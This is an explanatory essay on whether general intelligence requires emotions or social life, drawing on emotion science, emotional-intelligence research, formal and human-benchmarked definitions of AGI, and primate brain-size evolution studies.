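# Are emotion and social life necessary for general intelligence, and could intelligent beings form a society without emotions?

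## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

General intelligence is the ability to reach goals or solve problems across a wide range of situations, and not in one domain only. Whether a mind could have it without emotions or a social life is an old question in philosophy, and psychologists, biologists and AI researchers now argue about it too. One claim is that a mind without emotional and social capacities cannot be generally intelligent. Such a mind might do sums or play chess well, on this view, but it would flounder as soon as it had to decide what was worth doing. The opposing claim is that very intelligent non-human beings could live in an organised society with no emotions, and perhaps with no politics. (The opposition is only partial. Beings in an organised society do have a social life, so the second claim contradicts the first only about emotion.)

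The popular image of an emotionless intelligence is Spock, the half-Vulcan officer in *Star Trek*, whose Vulcan ancestors gave up emotion and became superhumanly rational. In *Emotion: The Science of Sentiment*, Dylan Evans links Spock to a "negative view" as old as Plato, which holds that emotions obstruct intelligent action or are at best harmless luxuries. Evans prefers the "positive view" that a creature with no emotions would be less intelligent than a human being. He grants that pride can draw an insulted man into a fight when walking away would have been safer, but he thinks that, over many situations, a mixture of reason and emotion does better than reason alone.

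### Four capacities

"Emotional and social capacities" covers at least four things: understanding emotions, having them, living among others, and caring about others. People who argue about the subject often shift from one to another. Adolphs (2016), in *How should neuroscience study emotions?*, similarly wants neuroscientists to distinguish between an emotional state, the conscious experience of it, the ability to attribute emotions to others, and the concepts people use to think and talk about emotion. The four capacities above can exist separately, and one case for each is enough to show this.

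Software can understand emotions, at least in the sense of recognising them, without having any. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI research, distinguishes programs that recognise, interpret and respond to human emotions from programs that have emotion-like states in their own decision-making. A program that labels a caller's voice as angry is in the first group, and it can do this without being in a state like anger itself.

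Crayfish seem to be the reverse case. Experimenters gave crayfish electric shocks or exposed them to social harassment, then put them in a maze with open and sheltered arms. The stressed animals explored less and avoided the open arms more. In *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues (2026) interpret this as anxiety rather than fear, because the animals were anticipating a danger that was not present. This interpretation doesn't require a crayfish to know what anxiety is or be able to recognize it in another crayfish.

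Herds show that animals can live together without concern for one another. A predator tends to seize the first animal it meets, so each animal protects itself by pressing towards the middle and leaving others at the edge as a shield. *Xenopsychology* (Freitas, 1984), a magazine article on possible alien minds, takes this account from the biologist Edward O. Wilson.

The octopus, also one of Freitas's examples, shows something like care without social life. Octopuses live alone and fight when crowded into a small tank, yet a female will often starve herself to death guarding her unhatched eggs. Freitas finds no maternal love for the young once they hatch, so whether guarding the eggs counts as caring depends on how broadly we define the word.

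Psychologists divide empathy into two kinds because it involves both sides of these distinctions. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another being feels. Affective empathy is feeling a matching or caring emotion in response. A good confidence trickster has plenty of cognitive empathy, since he can tell that his victim is lonely and exploit that. Cognitive empathy is a form of understanding and part of theory of mind, the wider ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others and predict their behaviour from these. Affective empathy requires having emotions. It often leads to caring, but a person upset by someone else's distress may leave the room instead of helping.

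### Four senses of "necessary"

The word "necessary" hides as much as "emotional" does. Someone who calls emotion necessary for intelligence could mean any of the following.

- **By definition.** Emotional or social skill is part of what "general intelligence" means. If so, no experiment could turn up a generally intelligent being without it, because nobody would agree to call such a being generally intelligent. Which abilities the existing tests count is a separate matter.
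- **Historically.** Minds came to be intelligent by way of emotion or social life. Masons need a wooden frame to build a stone arch, and then they take the frame away. A thing can be necessary in this sense and idle afterwards.
- **Functionally.** No design works without it. This is the keystone of the arch, not the frame.
- **Practically.** A mind could work without it but would do badly in a world full of people, much as a visitor can think perfectly well in a country whose language he doesn't speak and still fail to rent a flat.

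Evans's case for the positive view shows how easily these are confused. His argument is historical: emotions are complex traits, complex traits rarely evolve unless they bring some advantage, and emotions must therefore have helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. A reader commenting on the excerpt that Evans's publisher put online objected that the Vulcans in the series gave up emotion by adopting a philosophy, long after they had evolved. The question for them is therefore whether rational agents would choose to drop emotions once their society had reached a certain level. Evans would need a functional argument to answer that.

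Li and colleagues survey the functional dispute in AI. On one side they place AlphaGo, which has no emotional mechanism but plays Go, its only domain, extremely well. On the other they quote Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who thought the real question was "whether machines can be intelligent without any emotion". They conclude that the answer depends on the AI's purpose. Efficient tools probably don't need emotion, while an autonomous AI that lives among people probably does. This second judgement relies on two senses of "necessary". Functionally, an autonomous system needs some internal way of evaluating its situation. Practically, a system that deals with people all day gets on better if they find the interactions natural.

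Four capacities and four senses of "necessary" make sixteen possible claims, and one can consistently accept some and reject the rest. For example, one could hold that living in groups was historically necessary for human intelligence, but that caring about the group is not functionally necessary for anything.

### Emotion and feeling

Scientists have never agreed on what an emotion is. *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, a review of work on humans and animals, cites a count of 92 definitions and nine further statements by sceptics. According to the review, most researchers who study humans accept some version of a five-part view, in which an emotion is a loosely coordinated change in subjective experience, in thinking and attention, in readiness to act, in outward expression, and in the body and brain. The meaning of "a society without emotions" depends on whether its members must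 lack all five parts or only subjective experience.

Adolphs and Andler (2018), in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, propose leaving feelings out, at least to begin with. They imagine alien scientists who have no concept of conscious experience and come to Earth to explain how animals behave. The aliens could explain reflexes easily, but for more complex behaviour they would have to postulate internal states that they could not observe directly. Adolphs and Andler expect that one class of these states would roughly match what we call emotions. States in this class control behaviour more flexibly than reflexes do, but less flexibly than deliberation does. The aliens would identify each state by its causes and effects, without asking how it feels.

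Baciadonna and colleagues take the same approach and list seven marks that distinguish an emotion from a reflex. An emotion outlasts its trigger, grows with the strength of the trigger, is positive or negative, carries over to similar situations, engages the whole animal, starts automatically, and often sends a signal to others. The paper illustrates several of these marks with an experiment in which researchers passed a shadow over fruit flies, as a predator might, and measured how much the flies ran, hopped and froze. The responses grew with the strength of the trigger and outlasted it, and after repeated shadows the flies also left their food.

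In the functional sense, an emotion is a state, such as fear or anger, that evaluates a situation and changes attention, learning and action, whether or not the creature feels anything. A feeling is the conscious experience of an emotion.

Some prominent researchers reject that usage. *The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain*, a paper on consciousness, describes the disagreement. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio attributes emotion to the value-oriented behaviour of all living things, including bacteria, and reserves the word "feeling" for the conscious side. Lisa Feldman Barrett and Joseph LeDoux reserve emotion words for conscious states that the mind constructs by interpretation, and LeDoux has even claimed that emotions arose only after language. The choice of definition greatly affects which beings could form an "emotionless society". Hardly any living thing could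 belong to one under Damasio's definition, while under LeDoux's, a colony of highly intelligent but unconscious organisms would qualify even if they fled, fought and protected their young exactly as we do.

Evidence can help resolve a dispute over function. Researchers can look for the state in an animal's behaviour, see what happens to decisions when the relevant part of the brain is damaged, or build a machine without it. Feelings are much harder to study. Adolphs and Andler point out that there is no agreed, reliable measure of them except what people say, which rules out infants and every other species. *Bridging the Gap*, on human and animal emotions, similarly concludes that researchers can measure emotional states in animals systematically, but that inferring conscious feelings from the measurements remains problematic.

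General intelligence, as defined above, depends on what a being can achieve. If two beings handled every situation equally well and only one of them felt anything, they would be equally intelligent, though we might owe more to the one that felt. Someone who disagrees because feeling itself helps a being handle situations is making a claim about function, so the evidence about function bears on it. Adolphs and Andler also consider the objection that feeling is more central to emotion than to vision or memory, which scientists routinely study without considering experience. They accept that people usually include feeling in the concept of emotion. But pain and hunger also feel good or bad and drive behaviour, and they see no way to tell emotions from these by feel alone.

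### Emotional intelligence

Emotional intelligence is the ability to perceive, understand, use and manage emotions, one's own and other people's. The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer launched the idea as an academic concept. Salovey and Mayer (1990), in *Emotional intelligence*, began from the old debate over whether emotion helps or harms, looked for its place in traditional conceptions of intelligence, and drew the research on emotional skills into one framework, including the use of feelings to motivate and plan. They revised the model in 1997. The version that most psychologists now cite has four branches, as the overview *The Science of Emotional Intelligence* summarises it:

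1. perceiving emotions, for instance hearing the strain in a colleague's voice;
2. using emotions to help thinking, for instance saving the proofreading for a sober mood;
3. understanding emotions, for instance knowing that irritation can build into rage;
4. managing emotions, for instance calming oneself, or someone else, before a negotiation.

All four are abilities that a person can be better or worse at, like arithmetic. Popular versions of the idea added much more. In *Emotional Intelligence: New Ability or Eclectic Traits?*, Mayer, Salovey and David Caruso objected to definitions that include happiness, self-esteem and optimism, which are personality traits. The restriction matters for this question because a gloomy person may be much better at reading faces than a cheerful one.

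The four branches also include both abilities that require having emotions and abilities that may only require understanding them. A being without emotions might in principle perceive and understand other people's, and perhaps manage them, but it could not use its own emotions to help it think, or calm itself down. Asking whether intelligence requires emotional intelligence therefore raises at least two questions: whether it requires understanding emotions, and whether it requires having them.

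### The case for an emotionless society

No canonical text makes the full argument for an emotionless society. The argument below is reconstructed from several writers, most of whom hold only part of it.

1. Emotions are means that evolution produced for certain ends, such as staying alive and raising young.
2. A sufficiently intelligent being could serve the same ends by calculation.
3. Cooperation needs enforceable agreements or shared aims. It does not need affection.
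4. Political conflict comes from emotion, from things like pride, resentment and loyalty to one's own side.
5. So intelligent beings could run an organised society with neither emotions nor politics.

In this argument, politics means making binding collective decisions among members whose aims or beliefs differ. The first three steps support the part of the conclusion about emotion, and the fourth adds only the part about politics. Someone who rejects the fourth step can still believe that an emotionless society is possible, as long as it has politics.

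Robert Freitas, who wrote at length about extraterrestrial life, comes nearest to the first half of the argument. In both the magazine article and the earlier book behind it, *Xenology* (Freitas 1979), he follows the sociobiologists, who explain social behaviour by natural selection, and treats emotions as strategies for spreading genes. He argues that parental love helps spread genes in warm-blooded animals that have few young, which are born helpless and have a great deal to learn. Intelligent aliens that met none of these conditions, he suggests, probably wouldn't love their children. They might instead have emotions unknown to us, such as "badweather", his name for an emotion triggered by a change in air pressure that leads to furious burrowing, territorial displays and a great deal of sex.

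Freitas also writes that there are no universal emotions, because survival and intelligence "simply do not require it", and that very clever aliens may have no emotions at all. These are separate conclusions, since every intelligent species might have some emotions even if no single emotion is common to all of them. Freitas's evidence is again the octopus, which he calls the cleverest nonemotional creature on Earth. A male's heartbeat stays steady during mating. A hungry octopus sits and waits for the crabs to come back, whereas a mammal would search about in agitation. The undersea explorer Jacques Cousteau thought the octopus's timidity "a reasoned reaction", and Freitas takes this calculated prudence as a hint of what an emotionless intelligence might be like.

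Freitas uses the psychologist Magda Arnold's definition of emotion, in which a creature appraises something as good or bad, an inner state of arousal follows, and that state leads to action. He looks for the arousal in hormones and in the limbic system, a set of older structures in the mammalian brain, and in 1979 he held that only vertebrates had emotions. The evidence from crayfish and fruit flies that Baciadonna and colleagues discuss is hard to reconcile with that view. By "emotionless", Freitas means something like "without the bodily agitation of a mammal", and a being could fit that description and still have emotions in the functional sense.

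The second step usually rests on the idea that emotions are shortcuts for reasoning. Fear makes an animal run from danger, and a being that worked out the danger would run too. Evans rejects this step because he thinks a creature that had only reason would do worse overall. Adolphs and Andler raise a different difficulty, though they were not discussing this argument. If an emotion is whatever state does a certain job, then a calculation that did the whole job in the same way would be an emotion. So the second step has to mean that a being could get equally good results by a different sort of process, such as deliberately comparing outcomes, without the fast, lasting, whole-body states that Baciadonna and colleagues describe.

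*For fiction*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong about how evolved alien minds might differ from ours, contains a sketch of the third step. One participant imagines descendants of solitary hunters whose environment posed so many puzzles that intelligence was useful even without social rivalry. These creatures would cooperate to solve harder problems, and might never grow fond of anyone through long acquaintance. The participant calls the idea "recklessly speculative". Another argues that such minds are unlikely, because game theory shapes emotions and selection shapes any intelligent social animal much as it shaped us. A third replies that the aliens' emotions might then encode a different strategy from ours. In *The Science of Aliens, Part I*, a column in Air & Space, an astrobiologist expects any advanced alien species to have a social structure, but leaves open what would hold it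 together.

The fourth step has the fewest defenders. The opening post of *For fiction* comes close when it describes a fictional species whose members assume that anyone who disagrees with them is mistaken, and contrasts this with the human habit of forming rival groups and thinking the other group evil. Wilson's thought experiment points the other way. Freitas reports that Wilson imagined an insect-like society more intelligent and more complexly organised than ours, and listed its customs for comparison with an anthropologist's list of human ones. The insects have law and government but no marriage, joking, property rights or funeral rites, and they practise cannibalism and "queen obeisance". Wilson meant to show how peculiar human nature is, and he did not say that his insects lacked emotions.

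## Are social and emotional abilities part of general intelligence by definition?

The answer depends on how intelligence is defined, and psychologists have produced dozens of definitions. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects some of the best known. A few almost necessarily include social skill. Anne Anastasi defined intelligence as the abilities a person needs for "survival and advancement within a particular culture", and advancing far in a human culture requires some understanding of other people. Lewis Terman defined it as the ability to think abstractly, which someone living in isolation could have. A statement signed by 52 experts mentions reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning "among other things", but doesn't specify whether those other things include social skill.

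Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both computer scientists, wanted a definition that would apply to a machine or a fly as easily as to a person. They looked for what the psychologists' definitions had in common and settled on "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They treat reasoning, planning and other such abilities as causes of intelligence. By their definition, a mind that reached its goals using a capacity that humans lack would be just as intelligent.

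### A formula with no term for social skill

Legg and Hutter then turned their sentence into mathematics:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $\pi$ is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment: anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. A reward is a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how good the agent's current situation is.
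- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets in the sum. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts for 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description for about a millionth.
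- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the total, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

Legg and Hutter's example of a low scorer is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level. Its expected reward in chess is very high, but the chess environment has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in any other environment. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have brought reward would score higher.

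Other agents are part of $\mu$, the process that turns the agent's actions into rewards, just as the weather is. If reading a suspicious landlord's mood gets the agent a flat, then $V$ goes up in every environment with such a landlord, which raises the agent's intelligence. The same skill adds nothing in an environment without other agents. Social skill therefore counts towards intelligence only to the extent that the environments contain other agents and the rewards depend on them.

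How much would an agent lose by being hopeless with people? Some of the environments with the most weight do contain "others" of a sort. Legg and Hutter describe one in which the agent gets a reward whenever its action differs from its previous action. This could equally be a guessing game against an opponent who always expects the agent to repeat itself. Beating that opponent takes a memory for one move and no theory of mind whatever. A realistic human being presumably takes a far longer program to describe, and if the program is even a hundred bits longer, the weight falls by a factor of about $10^{30}$. So an agent could be helpless in human company and still get nearly the highest possible score. (There is a complication. $K$ ignores running time, so a fairly short program for the laws of physics, left running for long enough, might have people in it. For a practical test, Legg and Hutter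 suggest a substitute for $K$ that also counts running time.)

A reader who finds this result absurd can object to the weights. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. Someone who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 gets a mark, although a polynomial that fits the first four numbers continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to how well an agent makes decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure.

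A more technical problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a one-letter command for "a village full of people", villages would be among the simplest environments, and social skill would dominate the score. Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of agents can change with the language, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple languages. But in 2015, Hutter and Jan Leike showed that the measure becomes entirely subjective if the language is contrived enough. So we can't use the formula to determine how much social skill matters without first deciding how much weight to give social environments.

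Critics complain that Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence leaves out emotion. Legg and Hutter reply that emotion, like consciousness or love, is relevant only to the extent that it measurably affects performance in some well-defined environment, and that perhaps it does.

They also admit to a simplification. Humans judge internally whether a situation is good or bad, and their example is the pain of touching something hot. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system to make this judgement. For convenience, they make that system part of the environment, so the agent receives the judgement from outside. Evaluating a situation is a large part of what an emotion does, and in their formula that evaluation is already done for the agent.

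### Humans as the yardstick

Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, is also the last-named author of a paper that treats social ability very differently. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for Google DeepMind and others to measure how close AI systems are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), using the range of things human minds can do as the standard. It divides that range into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several basic faculties.

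Researchers would give the same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculate the share of people the system outperforms in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues write that if the system lagged behind people in even one of the ten faculties, it clearly could not match the generality of human intelligence. By that standard, a machine that excelled at everything except dealing with others would fall short.

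The appendix breaks social cognition down further. Social perception is reading cues such as facial expressions and tone of voice. The paper's definition of theory of mind explicitly includes reasoning about other people's emotions. Social skills cover following social norms, cooperating, negotiating, deceiving and persuading. Under speech, the appendix also lists the ability to express a wide range of emotions by varying the voice.

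None of these abilities requires having emotions or caring about anyone. The framework covers what a system can do, regardless of how it does it, so a system that can sound heartbroken on request gets credit whether or not anything in it resembles sadness. A con artist would also score well, since the list includes deception and persuasion (the paper notes that either could be considered harmful). Burnell and colleagues treat whether a system shares human values as a question about its "propensities", meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do, and they want researchers to test for these separately.

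The paper's claim is also limited to matching the generality of *human* intelligence. A system that fails to do so could still be very general in some other way, and the paper grants that some aspects of human cognition may well be irrelevant to machines. It presents the ten faculties as a hypothesis. It also says that good tests of social cognition are largely missing, and the link between weakness in a faculty and failure at real-world tasks still needs evidence.

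*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also uses a human standard, a "well-educated adult", and ten domains, each worth 10% of an overall score. But its domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. None of these is social or emotional, though theory of mind is worth 2% as part of on-the-spot reasoning. In one sample question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The crisps inside are mouldy, and the system has to judge whether she is likely to know. To earn the 2%, it has to match human accuracy on two published sets of such questions.

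A system with no theory of mind could therefore still score 98%. In practice it would probably score lower, because Hendrycks and colleagues spread social abilities across the other domains. Cognitive empathy comes under common sense and is worth another 2%, with no partial credit. Describing images well, which is one part of a 4% block for visual perception, requires recognising emotions in faces. The sample task for a speed test worth 1% is picking out the angriest-sounding of several voices. Even if the system lost all these points, including the whole visual block, it would score 91%.

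A score of 98% does not meet the definition, because only 100% signifies AGI. Theory of mind is therefore strictly necessary, even though it hardly affects the total. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the total. A system that scored 90% but could not store long-term memories would, they say, be a kind of amnesiac and badly impaired. Someone might say the same of a system that could not tell what anyone else knew or wanted. Theory of mind is not much of an obstacle, however, since they gave GPT-5, a model from 2025, full marks for it. As in DeepMind's framework, a system has to understand other minds, which it can do without having any emotions.

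### The argument from charisma

People who doubt that intelligence is very powerful sometimes point to the professor with a very high IQ who can't run a meeting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks this defines intelligence too narrowly. In a 2008 book chapter, he listed things other than book smarts that help people succeed, such as enthusiasm and social skills, and wrote that all of them are cognitive. Social skills, he said, reside in the brain, "not the liver". He and Nate Soares, with whom he wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, take the same view of charisma. They argue that because charisma is something a brain does, it is part of intelligence in the sense that matters for asking what a superhuman mind could accomplish.

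If charisma were part of intelligence just because the brain produces it, seasickness would be too. Charisma is a better candidate because it helps people reach many different goals, from raising money to getting a table at a full restaurant. With that premise added, the argument agrees with Legg and Hutter, and charisma is part of intelligence wherever there are people to charm. The chimpanzee remark is also fair, since the differences in social skill between people look small beside the difference between people and other animals.

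The objection to this is that power over others depends on more than ability. A judge who retires loses the power to send people to prison, though his brain hasn't changed. People leave a building when a fire officer tells them to, but they might ignore a cleverer stranger who said the same thing. Trust often takes years to build, and a newcomer hasn't had that time. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that winning trust and authority is itself a skill, and that swindlers do it in an afternoon. That is true of some trust and authority, but the rest depends on how other people and their institutions are arranged. In the formula, the judge's authority belongs to the environment, $\mu$, not to the agent, $\pi$, and summing over many environments is a way to avoid crediting an agent for landing in a convenient one. One can therefore accept that charisma is part of intelligence without accepting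 that a sufficiently intelligent being could talk anybody into anything.

### What happens when psychologists test people

In 1920, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed in *Harper's Magazine* that people have three kinds of intelligence: mechanical, abstract and social. Social intelligence was the ability to understand and manage other people and "to act wisely in human relations". He wrote that the best mechanic in a factory might fail as a foreman for lack of it. Social intelligence proved difficult to measure. In 1937, his son Robert Thorndike and Saul Stein reviewed the best-known test of the time and concluded that it mostly measured how well people handled words.

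People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists call the common factor behind this pattern *g*, for general intelligence. Most now place a layer of broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems or processing images, below *g*, and many narrow abilities below those. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten domains from the leading theory of this kind, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is why emotion has no domain of its own in their score. A 2018 revision of the theory lists emotional intelligence only tentatively among the broad abilities.

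Carolyn MacCann, Dana Joseph, Daniel Newman and Richard Roberts argued in 2014 that emotional intelligence is one of the broad abilities that fall under general intelligence, or *g*. They gave 688 college and community college students fifteen conventional tests, three for each of five broad abilities, and six tests of emotional intelligence, two each for perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. They then compared several statistical models of how the scores were related. One of the two that fitted adequately had *g* at the top and emotional intelligence in the middle layer, alongside the conventional broad abilities. In this model emotional intelligence had a loading of 0.80 on *g*. A loading works like a correlation, so squaring it gives the share of variation that the two have in common, here 64%. *g* does not account for the other 36% of the variation in emotional intelligence.

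The result is good evidence that the tests measure a mental ability rather than a trait such as cheerfulness. It is weaker evidence for a hierarchy with *g* at the top, because the other model that fitted adequately had no *g*, only eight correlated factors, five conventional and three emotional. The participants were also all students.

The six tests also left out using emotions to help thinking, the branch that most clearly requires having emotions. The tests of managing emotions don't require having any, because test-takers mostly judge how well an action would work for a character in a story. So MacCann and her colleagues placed mostly knowledge about emotions under *g*.

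Edwin Locke, a psychologist known for his work on goals and motivation, argued in 2005 that emotional intelligence is not a form of intelligence. He defined intelligence as the ability to grasp abstractions. Noticing one's own anger, in his view, requires looking inward, which people can learn to do but a very intelligent person may never bother to do. He also thought the concept had become too broad to mean anything, since its promoters had grouped empathy, self-control, planning, creative thinking and much else under one name with nothing to unite them.

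Locke's second complaint applies more to the popular versions of emotional intelligence than to the ability tests, which cover far fewer qualities. His first is more interesting because the 2014 result doesn't refute it. If emotional intelligence were just ordinary intelligence applied to emotions, it should have a high loading on *g*, and 0.80 is high. MacCann and her colleagues also describe emotional intelligence as the expression of intelligence in the domain of emotion. They and Locke mostly disagree about whether a domain of application should be called an intelligence, which data from students can't settle.

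Two abilities can also be correlated across a population but separate in a few people. Williams syndrome is a rare genetic condition in which a person lacks about 26 genes on one copy of chromosome 7. The average IQ is about 55 to 60, and tasks such as copying a pattern of blocks are especially hard. Yet people with the syndrome are often strikingly sociable. Many talk fluently, take a great interest in faces and walk up to strangers as if they were friends. Researchers once hoped this showed that social intelligence could remain intact when general intelligence was impaired.

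Later tests gave mixed results. In a 1998 study, adults with Williams syndrome were better than adults with another genetic condition and similar IQs at judging people's mental states from photographs of their eyes. But in 2000 Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan found that children with the syndrome were no better than other children with intellectual disabilities at working out what somebody with a false belief would do. In 2006 Daniela Plesa-Skwerer and colleagues found that people with the syndrome were no better than a group of similar age and IQ at recognising emotions from faces and voices. Many people with the syndrome also suffer from anxiety and make friends easily but find it hard to keep them. The wish for company is clearly separable from general ability, but skill with people is much less so.

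Some people do well in mathematics or science but are poor at reading others. In 1999 Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues tested a mathematician, a physicist and a computer scientist who all had Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis that psychiatrists now include in autism. The mathematician had won one of the highest prizes in his field. All three did poorly at judging mental states from the eyes, while their understanding of physical systems was normal or better. This is a small sample, but someone who holds that skill at reading others is part of general intelligence by definition would have to say that the mathematician had less of it than his work suggests, a few points less on Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring.

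### What a definition can settle

If we define general intelligence as requiring emotions, we settle only what to call intelligent. The calculating aliens that Freitas imagined would not qualify, but they could still cure diseases and build starships, and we would need another word for that ability. The definition leaves open whether such creatures could exist, how well they would cope and whether they could live together, which is what people usually want to know when they ask if intelligence needs emotion.

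None of the definitions above stipulates that an intelligent being must have emotions. The ones that use humans as the yardstick require an understanding of other minds, because nearly all humans have it. Someone who thinks that *having* emotions is necessary has to show that minds without them perform worse. Legg and Hutter would accept such a result as relevant, and so should anyone else who judges a mind by what it can do. But a test score alone can't provide it, because one can't tell from a good score whether emotion helped to produce it. One has to find or build a mind that lacks emotion and see whether its other abilities suffer.

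## Did social life make humans and other animals intelligent?

Many biologists think so. According to the social intelligence hypothesis, the hardest problems our ancestors faced came from other members of their group, and brains grew to cope with those problems. If this is true, social life was historically necessary for human intelligence, though a mind might now be intelligent without it.

In 1966, after studying lemurs in Madagascar, the primatologist Alison Jolly proposed an early version of the idea that social life made primates intelligent. The lemurs lived in lasting groups, as monkeys do, but were much worse at handling objects and learning about them. So primates could be social without being clever with objects. Because that cleverness had evolved only in primates that were already social, Jolly concluded that society probably came first.

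Ten years later the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey explained why social life might reward intelligence so heavily. He had watched gorillas in Rwanda, and they puzzled him. Apes do very well on laboratory tests, yet these gorillas had food all around them and little to fear from predators. He couldn't see what they needed their brains for, unless it was each other. His argument goes roughly like this:

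1. A fruit tree is a fixed problem. Once an animal has learned where the tree stands and when it ripens, there is nothing more to work out.
2. A rival reacts. To get the better of him, an animal has to predict what he will do, while he is trying to predict what it will do.
3. An animal that predicts slightly better than its neighbours gets more food, allies and mates, and leaves more young.
4. The young inherit the ability, so the average rises, and an animal that would once have been clever is now ordinary. The problem gets harder as the animals get better at it.

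Humphrey used Robinson Crusoe as an example. Crusoe faced plenty of practical problems on his desert island, but his life became really difficult only when Man Friday arrived.

This process rewards understanding others but not particularly caring about them, since an animal can use a good prediction to help a neighbour or to steal from it. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten titled their 1988 edited book on the subject *Machiavellian Intelligence*.

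### Brain size and group size

If the hypothesis is right, animals with more demanding social lives should have bigger brains, or at least more of the brain tissue that matters. In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar looked for this pattern in 38 genera of primates. He took the average size of their groups, $N$, and their neocortex ratio, $C$, which is the size of the neocortex (a brain region involved in memory, learning and processing information) divided by the size of the rest of the brain. The line that fitted best was

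$$\log_{10} N = 0.093 + 3.389 \, \log_{10} C$$

On this line, doubling the neocortex ratio multiplies group size by about ten. The human ratio is about 4.1, which gives a group of 148 people. This is the origin of "Dunbar's number", the popular claim that a person can keep up about 150 relationships. The estimate is very uncertain. When Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues redid the calculation in 2021 with newer data and methods, the 95% interval ran from 4 to 520 people in one analysis and from 2 to 336 in another.

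In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, Alex DeCasien describes how Dunbar's graphs convinced her as an undergraduate and how she came to doubt them as a doctoral student. One study had found that monogamous primates had the largest brains, while another had found the largest brains in species living in groups with several males and several females. Each research team thought its result fitted the social hypothesis, but if either result would have supported it, neither study tested it well.

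DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, compared more than 140 species, over three times as many as earlier studies. They controlled for body size and for shared ancestry, because closely related species may have inherited large brains from a common ancestor. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, but group size, social system and mating system did not predict brain size. In a university press statement, *Why are primates big-brained?* (2017), DeCasien suggested that eating fruit takes more mental effort than eating leaves, because fruit is scattered in space and time and often has a tough skin. The researchers added that this was a difference between species, which gives no reason to think that an individual monkey that eats more fruit will have a bigger brain.

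The main reply came five years later, in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) objected that the usual statistical method treats every species as if its brain had adapted instantly to its present way of life. They applied a model in which brains take time to adapt to 128 species, and found that diet and mating system both affected brain size. One of the largest increases in their model went with a change from males whose territories overlap those of several females to groups in which both sexes have several mates. Over the 73 million years of the family tree, that change would make brains about three times as large for a given body size. A diet of leaves made brains smaller, perhaps because digesting leaves takes so much energy that less remains for the brain. If so, the effect of diet depends on how much energy is available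 for the brain, and is weak evidence about how much intelligence an animal needs to find food.

Group size, Dunbar's original measure, did not recover. In the same analysis, doubling it *reduced* brain size by 2.7% over the whole period.

Dunbar and Susanne Shultz have a different explanation for the conflicting results, which is that researchers measured different things. Their paper *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (2022) compared 44 published analyses and found that sociality tends to correlate with absolute brain size and with the neocortex, while diet correlates with brain size relative to the body. They also report that neocortex size predicts group size. We would expect this if brains limit how many companions an animal can keep track of, but it doesn't show why the brains grew. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles,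 2025) points out that brains might have grown for some other reason and then made larger groups possible.

Brain size is also only a stand-in for intelligence. In 2016, Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues tested problem solving directly, with 140 zoo animals from 39 species of carnivore. Each animal had half an hour to get food out of a steel mesh box, scaled to its size, by sliding a bolt, and 49 succeeded. Species with larger brains for their bodies did better, but species that live in larger groups did not. Bears, which mostly live alone, opened the box almost 70% of the time. No meerkat or mongoose opened it, although several of these species live in close-knit groups. A defender of the social hypothesis could say that the bolt is a mechanical problem and that meerkats are good at dealing with other meerkats, but general intelligence is supposed to cover many kinds of problem. *Why big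 brains?*, a comparison of carnivores and primates, likewise found that ecological variables shape brain size in carnivores, whereas in primates it found some support for social variables too.

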